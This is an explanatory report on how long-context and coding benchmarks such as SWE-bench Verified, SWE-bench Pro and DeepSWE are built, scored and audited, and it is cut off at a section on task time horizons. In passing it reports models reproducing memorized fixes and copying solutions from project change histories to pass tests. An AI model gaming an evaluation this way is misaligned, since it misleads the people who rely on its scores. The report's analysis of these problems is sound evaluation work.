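Much of this evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced, and usable length has grown fast. Epoch AI found that the input length at which the best models reach 80% accuracy rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025. The best single estimates in its data rose 128-fold, from about 6,900 tokens to 877,000. Its fitted trend is 3,000-fold per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 20,000, so growth was very fast but the exact rate is highly uncertain. Epoch AI cautions that many real tasks are probably harder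 than its two tests.

Models have kept improving on the eight-needle version of MRCR, which was far too hard for the models of mid-2025. For inputs between 512,000 and about a million tokens, the blog CodingFleet lists 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 74.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra scored 100% on inputs between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a long-standing problem with long contexts.

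On this test, that seems right, but MRCR requires a model only to find and copy a passage, not to draw conclusions from it. Searching a million tokens is also not a long task in METR's sense, since many people could split the text between them. Newer models are not always better at this kind of search. CodingFleet gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76% near a million tokens and its successor, Opus 4.7, only 32.2%.

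Models have more room to improve on other tests. Agentpedia, another blog, quotes GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, a sister model of Fable 5. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models with questions that require analyzing a whole collection of documents. In the table, K stands for a thousand tokens and M for a million.

| Model | Test | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
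|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 100% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, multi-step | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, multi-step | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| GPT-5.5 | ATLAS, artificial tasks | 89.4 (average, 8K–128K) | 78.6 (average, 8K–1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ATLAS, artificial tasks | 89.0 (average, 8K–128K) | 77.2 (average, 8K–1M) |
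| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ATLAS, artificial tasks | 86.4 (average, 8K–128K) | 66.3 (average, 8K–1M) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ATLAS, artificial tasks | 82.5 (average, 8K–128K) | 56.6 (average, 8K–1M) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CorpusQA | 80.2 (128K) | 50.7 (1M) |

Every model in the table does worse on the longer inputs, but scores from different tests are not comparable. Astra's 96.3% and Mythos 5's 79.4 do not show that Astra handles long texts better, because the two models were given different tasks. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on GraphWalks at a million tokens when the question asked only for a point's parents, which takes one step. Its score was 18 points lower at the same length when the question took several steps.

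The ATLAS figures are averages over all lengths up to the limit, and about half the weight in the million-token average goes to lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens. Scores also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When the longer inputs were included, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average on MRCR fell from 85.0 to 49.7, but it still averaged 98.3 on a task that requires learning to classify items from examples in the prompt. On ATLAS's more realistic tasks, the four models in the table averaged between 65 and 75 up to 128,000 tokens, and between 54 and 66 up to a million.

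Some of the drops in ATLAS come from the size of the model's window. When an input was too long for a model, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of the text. GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, so at 512,000 and a million tokens it received only part of the input. Its fall from 4th place overall to 8th is therefore weak evidence about how well it uses the text it does receive. These cuts don't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop, because its window holds about a million tokens.

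### What to ask for beside the advertised window

A useful claim about long context states the task, the input length, the accuracy and where in the input the relevant information appears. A developer that says only that its model has "a million tokens of context" provides none of these. OpenAI provides all but the last for GPT-6 Astra, which scores 96.3% at reproducing one of eight similar passages in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens.

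Tests with the same name can differ. Stanford CRFM's comparison *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that developers had used different versions of the needle test and MRCR. Google tested Gemini 2.0 on an internal version of MRCR that outsiders could not run, and Meta did not specify which needle test it had used for Llama 4. For MRCR, readers should at least check how many needles were used.

To interpret a long-context score, a reader needs to know whether it was measured at the stated length or averaged over inputs that include much shorter ones. Accuracy can also depend on how much the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's table gives the best score at any reasoning effort setting, which may be higher than what a user gets by default.

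The detail most often missing from long-context results is where in the input the evidence appeared. RULER, for example, reports one number per length, so a model that always missed evidence in the middle could get the same score as one whose errors were spread evenly. Users who depend on long documents can check for this by picking facts from the beginning, middle and end of a typical file, asking about each in words the file does not use, and repeating the questions with only the relevant pages. If the answers are better with only those pages, the file's length is reducing accuracy.

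## How a coding benchmark produces a score

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for most later coding benchmarks. Its tasks come from real projects, which average 438,000 lines of code. At roughly ten tokens a line, a project that size is more than four times as long as a million-token context window, so the model has to find the relevant part instead of reading everything.

### One task from start to finish

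The raw material comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its code and the history of every change. A user who finds a fault can report it by opening an issue. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories, including the website framework Django and the chart library Matplotlib. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and dropped pull requests where no test went from failing to passing or the software would not install or run. That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests.

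OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" when it should have returned the formula. The function had used a variable before giving it a value. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was just before the fix, but not the programmer's fix or the new tests.

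An agent would typically search for `kernS`, run the failing line, work out when the variable is left without a value, and edit the function. Its answer is a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The benchmark's software applies the patch to the old code and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the programmer's fix. In the SymPy task, `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` must equal 2*x/(x-1).
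- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the programmer's fix. They are there to catch patches that break something else.

The model passes the task only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the fault but breaks one unrelated feature scores zero. The average task has about 120 tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so whether the fault counts as fixed often depends on a single test. The tests don't measure whether the code is readable or whether a maintainer would accept it.

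The first models tested on SWE-bench wrote each patch in one go rather than working as agents. They were given files that software had picked because they shared words with the issue. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. Raising the limit from 13,000 tokens of files to 50,000 made the right file more likely to be included, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%, an early case of accuracy falling with input length. Even when given exactly the files that needed changing, it solved only 4.8%.

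### What Verified and Pro changed

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. In one, passing the hidden test required the exact wording of a warning that did not appear in the issue. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three rating each task. It dropped a task if any rater saw a serious flaw in the description or the tests, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. From those left, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

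The screeners also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. They put 196 of the 500 tasks at under 15 minutes, 259 at between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 at more than an hour. They based these estimates on reading the tasks rather than timing anyone doing them.

GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a larger share of short tasks, which explains part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as one would expect if the screeners had mostly removed impossible tasks.

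Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, objected that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Their benchmark leaves out trivial edits and takes at most 100 tasks from any repository. Its 1,865 tasks fall into three parts:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other repositories. Scale AI, the company behind Pro, keeps it secret so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks.
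- The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI publishes the scores but not the code.

| | SWE-bench | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 1,865 (731 public) |
| Repositories | 12 | 12 | 41 |
| Languages | Python | Python | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go |
| Size of the original fix | 33 lines in 1.7 files on average | 1–2 lines in 161 tasks | 107 lines in 4.1 files on average |
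| Estimated human time | 78% under an hour | 91% under an hour | "hours to days" for the long tasks |

Pro's tasks are longer, but their instructions are also much more detailed. One task is to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, fetch details from Google Books when Amazon has none. The model gets a rewritten description, a list of requirements (for example, to log a warning and skip the book if Google returns several matches) and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests will call. Without the requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which reject valid solutions that use other names or behave slightly differently. A high score on Pro is therefore better evidence that a model can carry out a detailed specification than that it can handle a vague request.

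According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's result at medium effort with a $2 cost limit. Deng and colleagues also report 41.8% for GPT-5 at high effort in their main results, so looser settings probably account for much of the rise. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of Pro because of faulty tasks, as it had with Verified.

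### Pass rates and repeated attempts

The pass rate is tasks passed divided by tasks attempted, but testers have to decide what counts as attempted and passed. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified*, because the rest don't work on its systems. A model that passes 400 of the 484 scores 82.6%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 80.0% to 83.2%.

The testing company Vals AI had to account for refusals when it scored Claude Fable 5.1, which refuses some tasks that look like hacking or biology. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), older Claude models were used as a fallback for those tasks. The score on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark was 85.0% with their help, and 79.0% if every task they had helped with counted as a failure. The lower figure is closer to what Fable 5.1 does alone, and the higher one to what a customer with the same fallback would get.

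A plain pass rate is also known as pass@1, because the model gets one try per task. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model's chance of solving a particular task is p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over all tasks. Testers don't know p, so they run the model n times on each task, count the successes c, and calculate

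pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 tries. There are 210 ways to pick four of the ten, and 35 of them contain no success, so pass@4 for this task is 1 − 35/210, or 83%.

The first formula can be badly wrong when applied to the overall score. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, four attempts would have raised its score to 96%. Evidently, Sol could solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and repeated attempts make little difference to either kind. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so most of its failures were on tasks that it could sometimes solve.

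Pass@k is useful to someone who can tell which attempt worked, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. A programmer who has to read four long patches and guess may be no better off than with a single patch. The kind of system that made the attempts also matters. The *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review them. It also has a "Bash Only" view for comparing the models themselves, in which every model works in the same basic scaffold.

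### The margin of error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its authors could have chosen, and with a different sample the score would have been a little different. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true rate on tasks of this kind. For a model that passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The margin is about 3.5 points either way, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anything from 76.5% to 83.5%.

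Scale AI shows such margins on its leaderboard for Pro. The software vendor Morph quotes leaderboard scores of 39.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 38.7% for Qwen3 Coder 480B, each plus or minus 3.55 points. The formula gives almost exactly the same margin for 731 tasks. The gap between the two models is about six tasks, so their order is very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Smaller benchmarks have wider margins of error. DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 tasks, according to Vellum, another software vendor. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7%, a difference of one or two tasks. Each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks because each one is so large that agents use 27 million tokens per attempt on average. A model that solved six of the 20 would score 30%, with a margin of error of around 20 points.

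Some leads are far too large to be due to chance. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores of 65.5% for Fable 5 and 45.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, with margins of error of just over 6 points. The next three models all scored about 41%, so their differences from Opus 4.8 and from each other are within the margin of error.

Overlapping margins don't always mean that two models are tied, though. When both have done the same tasks, it is better to compare them task by task. Suppose model A passes 83% of 500 tasks and model B 80%. If one treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference is 3 points with a margin of 4.8, which could easily be chance. But most tasks are easy for both models or too hard for both, and those tasks say nothing about which is better. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If A alone passes 25 tasks and B alone passes 10,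 the standard error of the difference is

√(25 + 10 − (25 − 10)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 0.012

and the margin shrinks to 2.3 points. A is probably better after all. A reader can do this calculation only if the testers publish results for each task, and launch tables give just the totals.

The formula for the standard error can understate the uncertainty in a score because it treats tasks as independent. Tasks from one repository share code, tools and conventions, so a model that struggles with one of them will often struggle with the rest. Deng and colleagues found repositories in which every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, and others in which some models solved more than half.

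Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per repository and ρ is the correlation between results within a repository. Pro's public set has about 66 tasks per repository. Even if ρ were only 0.05 (an illustrative value), the 731 tasks would carry as much information as 171 independent ones, and the margin would double to about 7 points. The wider margin applies when predicting how a model will do on other projects. It matters less when comparing two models on the same tasks, since a hard repository is usually hard for both.

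All these margins reflect only chance in which tasks were selected. If a fifth of the tasks are faulty, or the answers were in the training data, adding more tasks of the same kind won't correct the score.

### How much the choice of tasks matters

Choosing a different benchmark affects a model's score much more than sampling error does. The table shows scores for three models from the first half of 2026. The top three rows are developers' own figures, collected by R&D World (2026). The APEX-SWE scores come from Mercor, and the last two rows come from *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026).

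| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% | 88.6% | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| APEX-SWE | 65.5% | 45.3% | 40.8% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | 46.5% | 39.8% | 56.8% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, "tasteful" | 29.1% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

Opus 4.8 loses 19 points between Verified and Pro, two benchmarks with the same basic design. Fable 5 loses 15. (The 80.3% that DataNorth gives for Fable 5 on Pro is Mythos 5's score in the figures collected by R&D World, a difference of about two tasks.)

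The two Senior SWE-Bench rows cover the same tasks, marked differently. The basic score leaves out design preferences and the verdict of a "taste judge", which the "tasteful" score includes. GPT-5.5 has the highest basic score of the three models but the lowest tasteful score. Which model is best at this benchmark therefore depends on whether one cares about the style of the code or only about whether it works.

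Other benchmarks don't start from a GitHub issue. In Terminal-Bench, an agent gets a command line and a goal, such as building a program or setting up a server, and tests check the state of the machine afterwards. This covers a wider range of computer work than repairing Python libraries. In May 2026, SWE-bench's developers released ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch. Epoch AI's MirrorCode similarly requires a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. In such tasks, the model has to make all the design decisions that are already made in a SWE-bench repository.

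SWE-bench has largely disappeared from the launch tables of the strongest models. OpenAI's September 2026 coding table for GPT-6 Astra lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, FrontierCode 1.1, a set of internal database tasks and a combined index. In November, Anthropic reported results on FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's model 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 51% on FrontierCode 1.1.

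Results from the newer benchmarks conflict just as much. On DeepSWE, Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8%, almost the same as Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 19.1%, against Astra's 57.9%. Anyone who saw only the DeepSWE result would think the two models were equally good at coding.

Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%. Fable 5.1 had scored 50.9% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, and comparing that score with Fable 5.2's 49.1% would make the newer model look slightly worse.

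## What audits of coding benchmarks found

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-bench Pro in July, and abandoned both. In each benchmark, it found hidden tests that reject solutions meeting every requirement in the task description. Other researchers found that the tests also accept many wrong solutions, and that models have memorized some of the answers from their training data.

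### The tasks that o3 kept failing

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

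The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a solution that calls its function anything else crashes the tests. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that aren't in the description. One SymPy task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate faults. The tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one. The remaining seven flawed tasks had miscellaneous problems.

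OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 Verified tasks it audited, or 59.4%. It audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests would be more common, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, but the full share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked the whole set. It had two AI models read each task's description and tests, and flagged a task only if both judged that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. This flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On tasks whose quality was already known, the method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

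### Scores above the ceiling

If the tests for the 82 tasks OpenAI found flawed always rejected correct solutions, a model that solved every other task would pass 418 of 500, or 83.6%. Scores soon exceeded that, with R&D World listing 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Claude Fable 5 passed 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones, even if it passed all 418 others.

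The tests for the flawed tasks do not always reject correct solutions. OpenAI called these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and a solution can still pass a narrow test if it happens to make the same choices as the original programmer. On the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, the 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard succeeded 31% of the time on average, compared with 88% on the rest.

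A model gets the same score whether it makes the expected choice by luck, works it out from the repository, remembers the original fix, or looks that fix up during the test. Working it out from the repository, for instance by copying how similar functions name things or handle errors, is a real programming skill.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, one of them very likely from memory. That task, from Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", so it had evidently learned about the change from material published after the fix. The best score on Verified was still 80.9% when OpenAI reported this, so scores below the ceiling can be inflated too.

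### How much models remember

To look for memorized answers more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified, for up to 15 turns each. All three models produced details that could only have come from training. Given part of one sentence as a hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a bug in Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for an Astropy task and reproduced the four changed lines and the programmer's comment above them word for word.

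GPT-5 was given the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. But OpenAI published only a few of the strongest examples and no overall rate. The audit therefore shows that models from three developers had memorized some tasks, but it doesn't establish whether they had memorized most of them.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the rate of leakage. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and compared its answers with the hidden fix. For every model they tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed signs of leakage. This includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which anyone who knows Django well could often guess. A stricter and more informative figure is the share of tasks for which the model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests,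 which was more than 18%.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories to see how much the scores depended on the models' familiarity with them. Their software renamed files, functions and classes, so a class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reworded the issue, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the fault, all without changing what the program did.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Share of score kept |
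|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the most leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |

The new names caused most of the drop in score, and rewording the issue had almost no effect. To test whether the disguise simply makes code harder to read, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks newer than the model. They came from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a project that keeps collecting fresh tasks from GitHub so that models cannot have trained on them. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the familiarity explanation, but only weakly, because if the model had lost a quarter of its score, as it did on Verified, it would have solved only about five fewer tasks.

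An agent can also be familiar with a project without knowing the answer to a task. That familiarity is a legitimate advantage, like that of a programmer who has worked on Django for years and finds a fault there faster than a newcomer. In one Django task, the disguise increased the agent's work from 37 steps to 217, but the agent still submitted the same patch.

Some developers now screen their own results. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe leaving out tasks that showed signs of memorization. For Mythos Preview, a published summary of the system card says Anthropic had a Claude model estimate how likely each patch was to come from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic concluded that contamination did not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. That may be right, but the check was not independent,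 since Anthropic ran it with one of its own models.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported on a check of 100 random Pro tasks and urged readers not to switch. OpenAI came to agree and withdrew its recommendation on July 8 (the date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). By then, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

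OpenAI began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running its tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher then decided whether it was broken. OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken this way, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. Neither figure includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter didn't flag.

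OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the description does not mention, like the function name in the Pylint task.
- Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the tests check and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two.
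- Low-coverage tests check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives the example of a website where people should be able to register without an email address. Both tests supply one, so they never try the new feature.

Strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts lower scores by making good solutions fail. Scores rise when low-coverage tests let bad solutions pass. OpenAI's agents classified 4.1% of the benchmark as having low-coverage tests, while its engineers classified 9.4% that way.

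By the agents' count, that leaves roughly 170 tasks that would reject correct solutions, which would limit an honest score to about 77%. The record of 80.3% is 26 tasks above this limit. The estimate is rough because a task can have several flaws, but the best models seem to have been passing tasks on Pro that the auditors thought they should fail, as they did on Verified.

OpenAI had a stake in this judgment because its GPT-5.5 had scored well below Anthropic's models on Pro. But auditors without such a stake found similar problems, and so did the benchmark's developers.

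### Datacurve's audit and Scale AI's revision

Datacurve published an audit of Scale AI's benchmark, Pro, in May 2026, together with its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It therefore had an interest in showing that Pro was poor and DeepSWE was good.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks each from DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro, ran ten model setups on each task three times, and had an AI model judge whether each patch solved the problem. By that judge's verdicts, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests.

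That makes 900 attempts per benchmark, but a faulty test repeats the same error across attempts, so the effective sample size is closer to 30. This gives the 24% figure a margin of error of around 15 points. The figure is consistent with OpenAI's results but would not have been conclusive alone.

DeepSWE's design avoids some of Pro's weaknesses. According to Epoch AI, programmers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects concerned, so there was no public fix to memorize. The tests check what the program does rather than how the code is written. But *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks. In the two cases it examines closely, every audited attempt still passed the official tests, so this flaw probably lowers scores less than it does on Pro.

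Scale AI responded to the criticism in October with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Together, these tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, about twice the share OpenAI estimated was broken. But the two figures measure different things, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for example so that a task runs the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. In 141 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions did not state.

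The repair team added the missing requirement to the instructions rather than loosening the tests, then had an engineer who had never seen the task solve it from the new text. In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test checked for the name "Sample", but the original instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". None of the setups tested on the old version solved it. After the team added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems it tried solved the task.

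Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in V2, failing four. This is good evidence that most of the remaining failures on the old version came from flaws in the tasks. The new instructions tell models more, so the 19-point rise over the old record of 80.3% does not mean that ability improved by that much. Dan and colleagues blocked internet access so that agents could not download the fixes, but they cannot rule out that models learned the fixes in training.

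### Errors in both directions

On Verified, researchers have measured how much strict tests lower scores and how much weak tests raise them. Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the unfair requirements in flagged tasks, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Some of these would have passed any weaker test. When the model loosened tests that seemed fair, 29% of failed patches passed. If every newly passing patch were correct, the top 30 submissions would each gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit.

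In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for a coding benchmark, partly by having an AI model invent plausible but wrong patches and then adding tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted (about one in five). One Django task involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would crash if the password were a number.

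The stronger tests lowered scores by 14.6 points on average, and the leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues could see the original fix when they wrote the tests, so some may be too strict, although the researchers tried to remove those.

The two corrections partly cancel out, so a score of 78% could be close to correct even if many of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong.

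### What a rising score consists of

The early rise on Verified, from GPT-4o's 33.2% in 2024 to about 75% in 2025, probably mostly reflects ability. Disguising the repositories lowered scores by at most 14 points, and models kept at least three quarters of their original scores. A model might still recognize a fault under new names, so this is an incomplete test of memory, but memory alone is unlikely to explain a 42-point rise.

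The most recent gain is different from earlier ones. Between the record of 80.9% in February 2026 and Fable 5's 95.0%, the best score rose by about 70 tasks. If the earlier record holder had passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, as GPT-5.2 did, it had passed 374 of the other 418. That left only 44 of those to gain, so at least 26 of the 70 new passes must have come from flawed tasks. If it had passed none of the flawed tasks, at least 57 must have. The minimum share of the gain from flawed tasks, which a model needs more than the description to pass, would therefore be between about a third and four fifths.

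Nobody has yet established how many of those passes come from memory and how many from good guesses. Aggarwal and Hu suggest that it could help to ask models for the unstated details, with and without access to the repository, and to compare models released at different times. A model that knows the details without seeing the code is probably remembering them, while one that needs the code is more likely to be inferring them. Until someone runs this experiment, a score in the nineties is best read as showing that the model can do nearly all the sound tasks and also has some mixture of memory and a good sense of what the original programmers would do.

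Memorization probably matters less on Pro. OpenAI found fewer and weaker cases of it when it questioned models, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But looser test settings account for perhaps a third of the 57-point rise, judging by GPT-5's results under different limits. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' change histories, so the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped Pro in mid-June.

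### When a flawed benchmark still ranks models correctly

A flawed task that no model can pass takes the same amount off every score and leaves the order unchanged. More generally, if f is the share of flawed tasks, s a model's pass rate on sound tasks and g its pass rate on flawed ones, then

score = (1 − f) × s + f × g

Two models with the same g are always ranked correctly, though their scores are slightly closer together than they should be. If g differs, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose model A passes about 13 more (3%) of Verified's 418 sound tasks than model B. If B remembers more of the original fixes and passes 14 more of the 82 flawed tasks than A, B gets the higher score.

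No plausible correction would reverse a large gap, such as the one between GPT-4o and a model that scores 80%. But the gaps among the leaders are small. The top five submissions in Yu and colleagues' study were within 12 tasks of each other. Aggarwal and Hu's correction could add 33 tasks to one submission and 60 to another, changing the gap between them by up to 27. It would change the rank of 28 of the top 30, by as many as ten places. With Yu and colleagues' stronger tests, all 30 changed rank, and the leader fell to fifth.

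Comparisons between developers, or between older and newer models, are especially risky because the models' training data differ. For example, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 on Artificial Analysis's coding index when the index replaced Pro with DeepSWE, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on Pro but between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests.

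Repaired tasks can rank models only while the models still fail some of them. On Pro V2, Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. Dan and colleagues say that such gaps are not differences in capability. The benchmark still separates weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 87.2%. It can also help developers find faults in their products, when a product fails a task that every recent system solves.

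Near the top of a benchmark, small errors in the score also cause large errors in anything calculated from it. A commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview* converted Verified scores into time horizons, getting 6 hours for Opus 4.6 (80.8%) and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview (93.9%). The commenter had never published the method because the horizons "could really be anything" if the highest possible Verified score is unknown.

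## How a task time horizon is calculated and how fast it has grown

To calculate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The horizon of the best models grew from a few minutes of human work in early 2023 to about a work week in September 2026. Growth has also sped up. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon doubles about every seven months. Its November 2026 estimate is about 3.6 months.

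### Choosing the tasks and timing people

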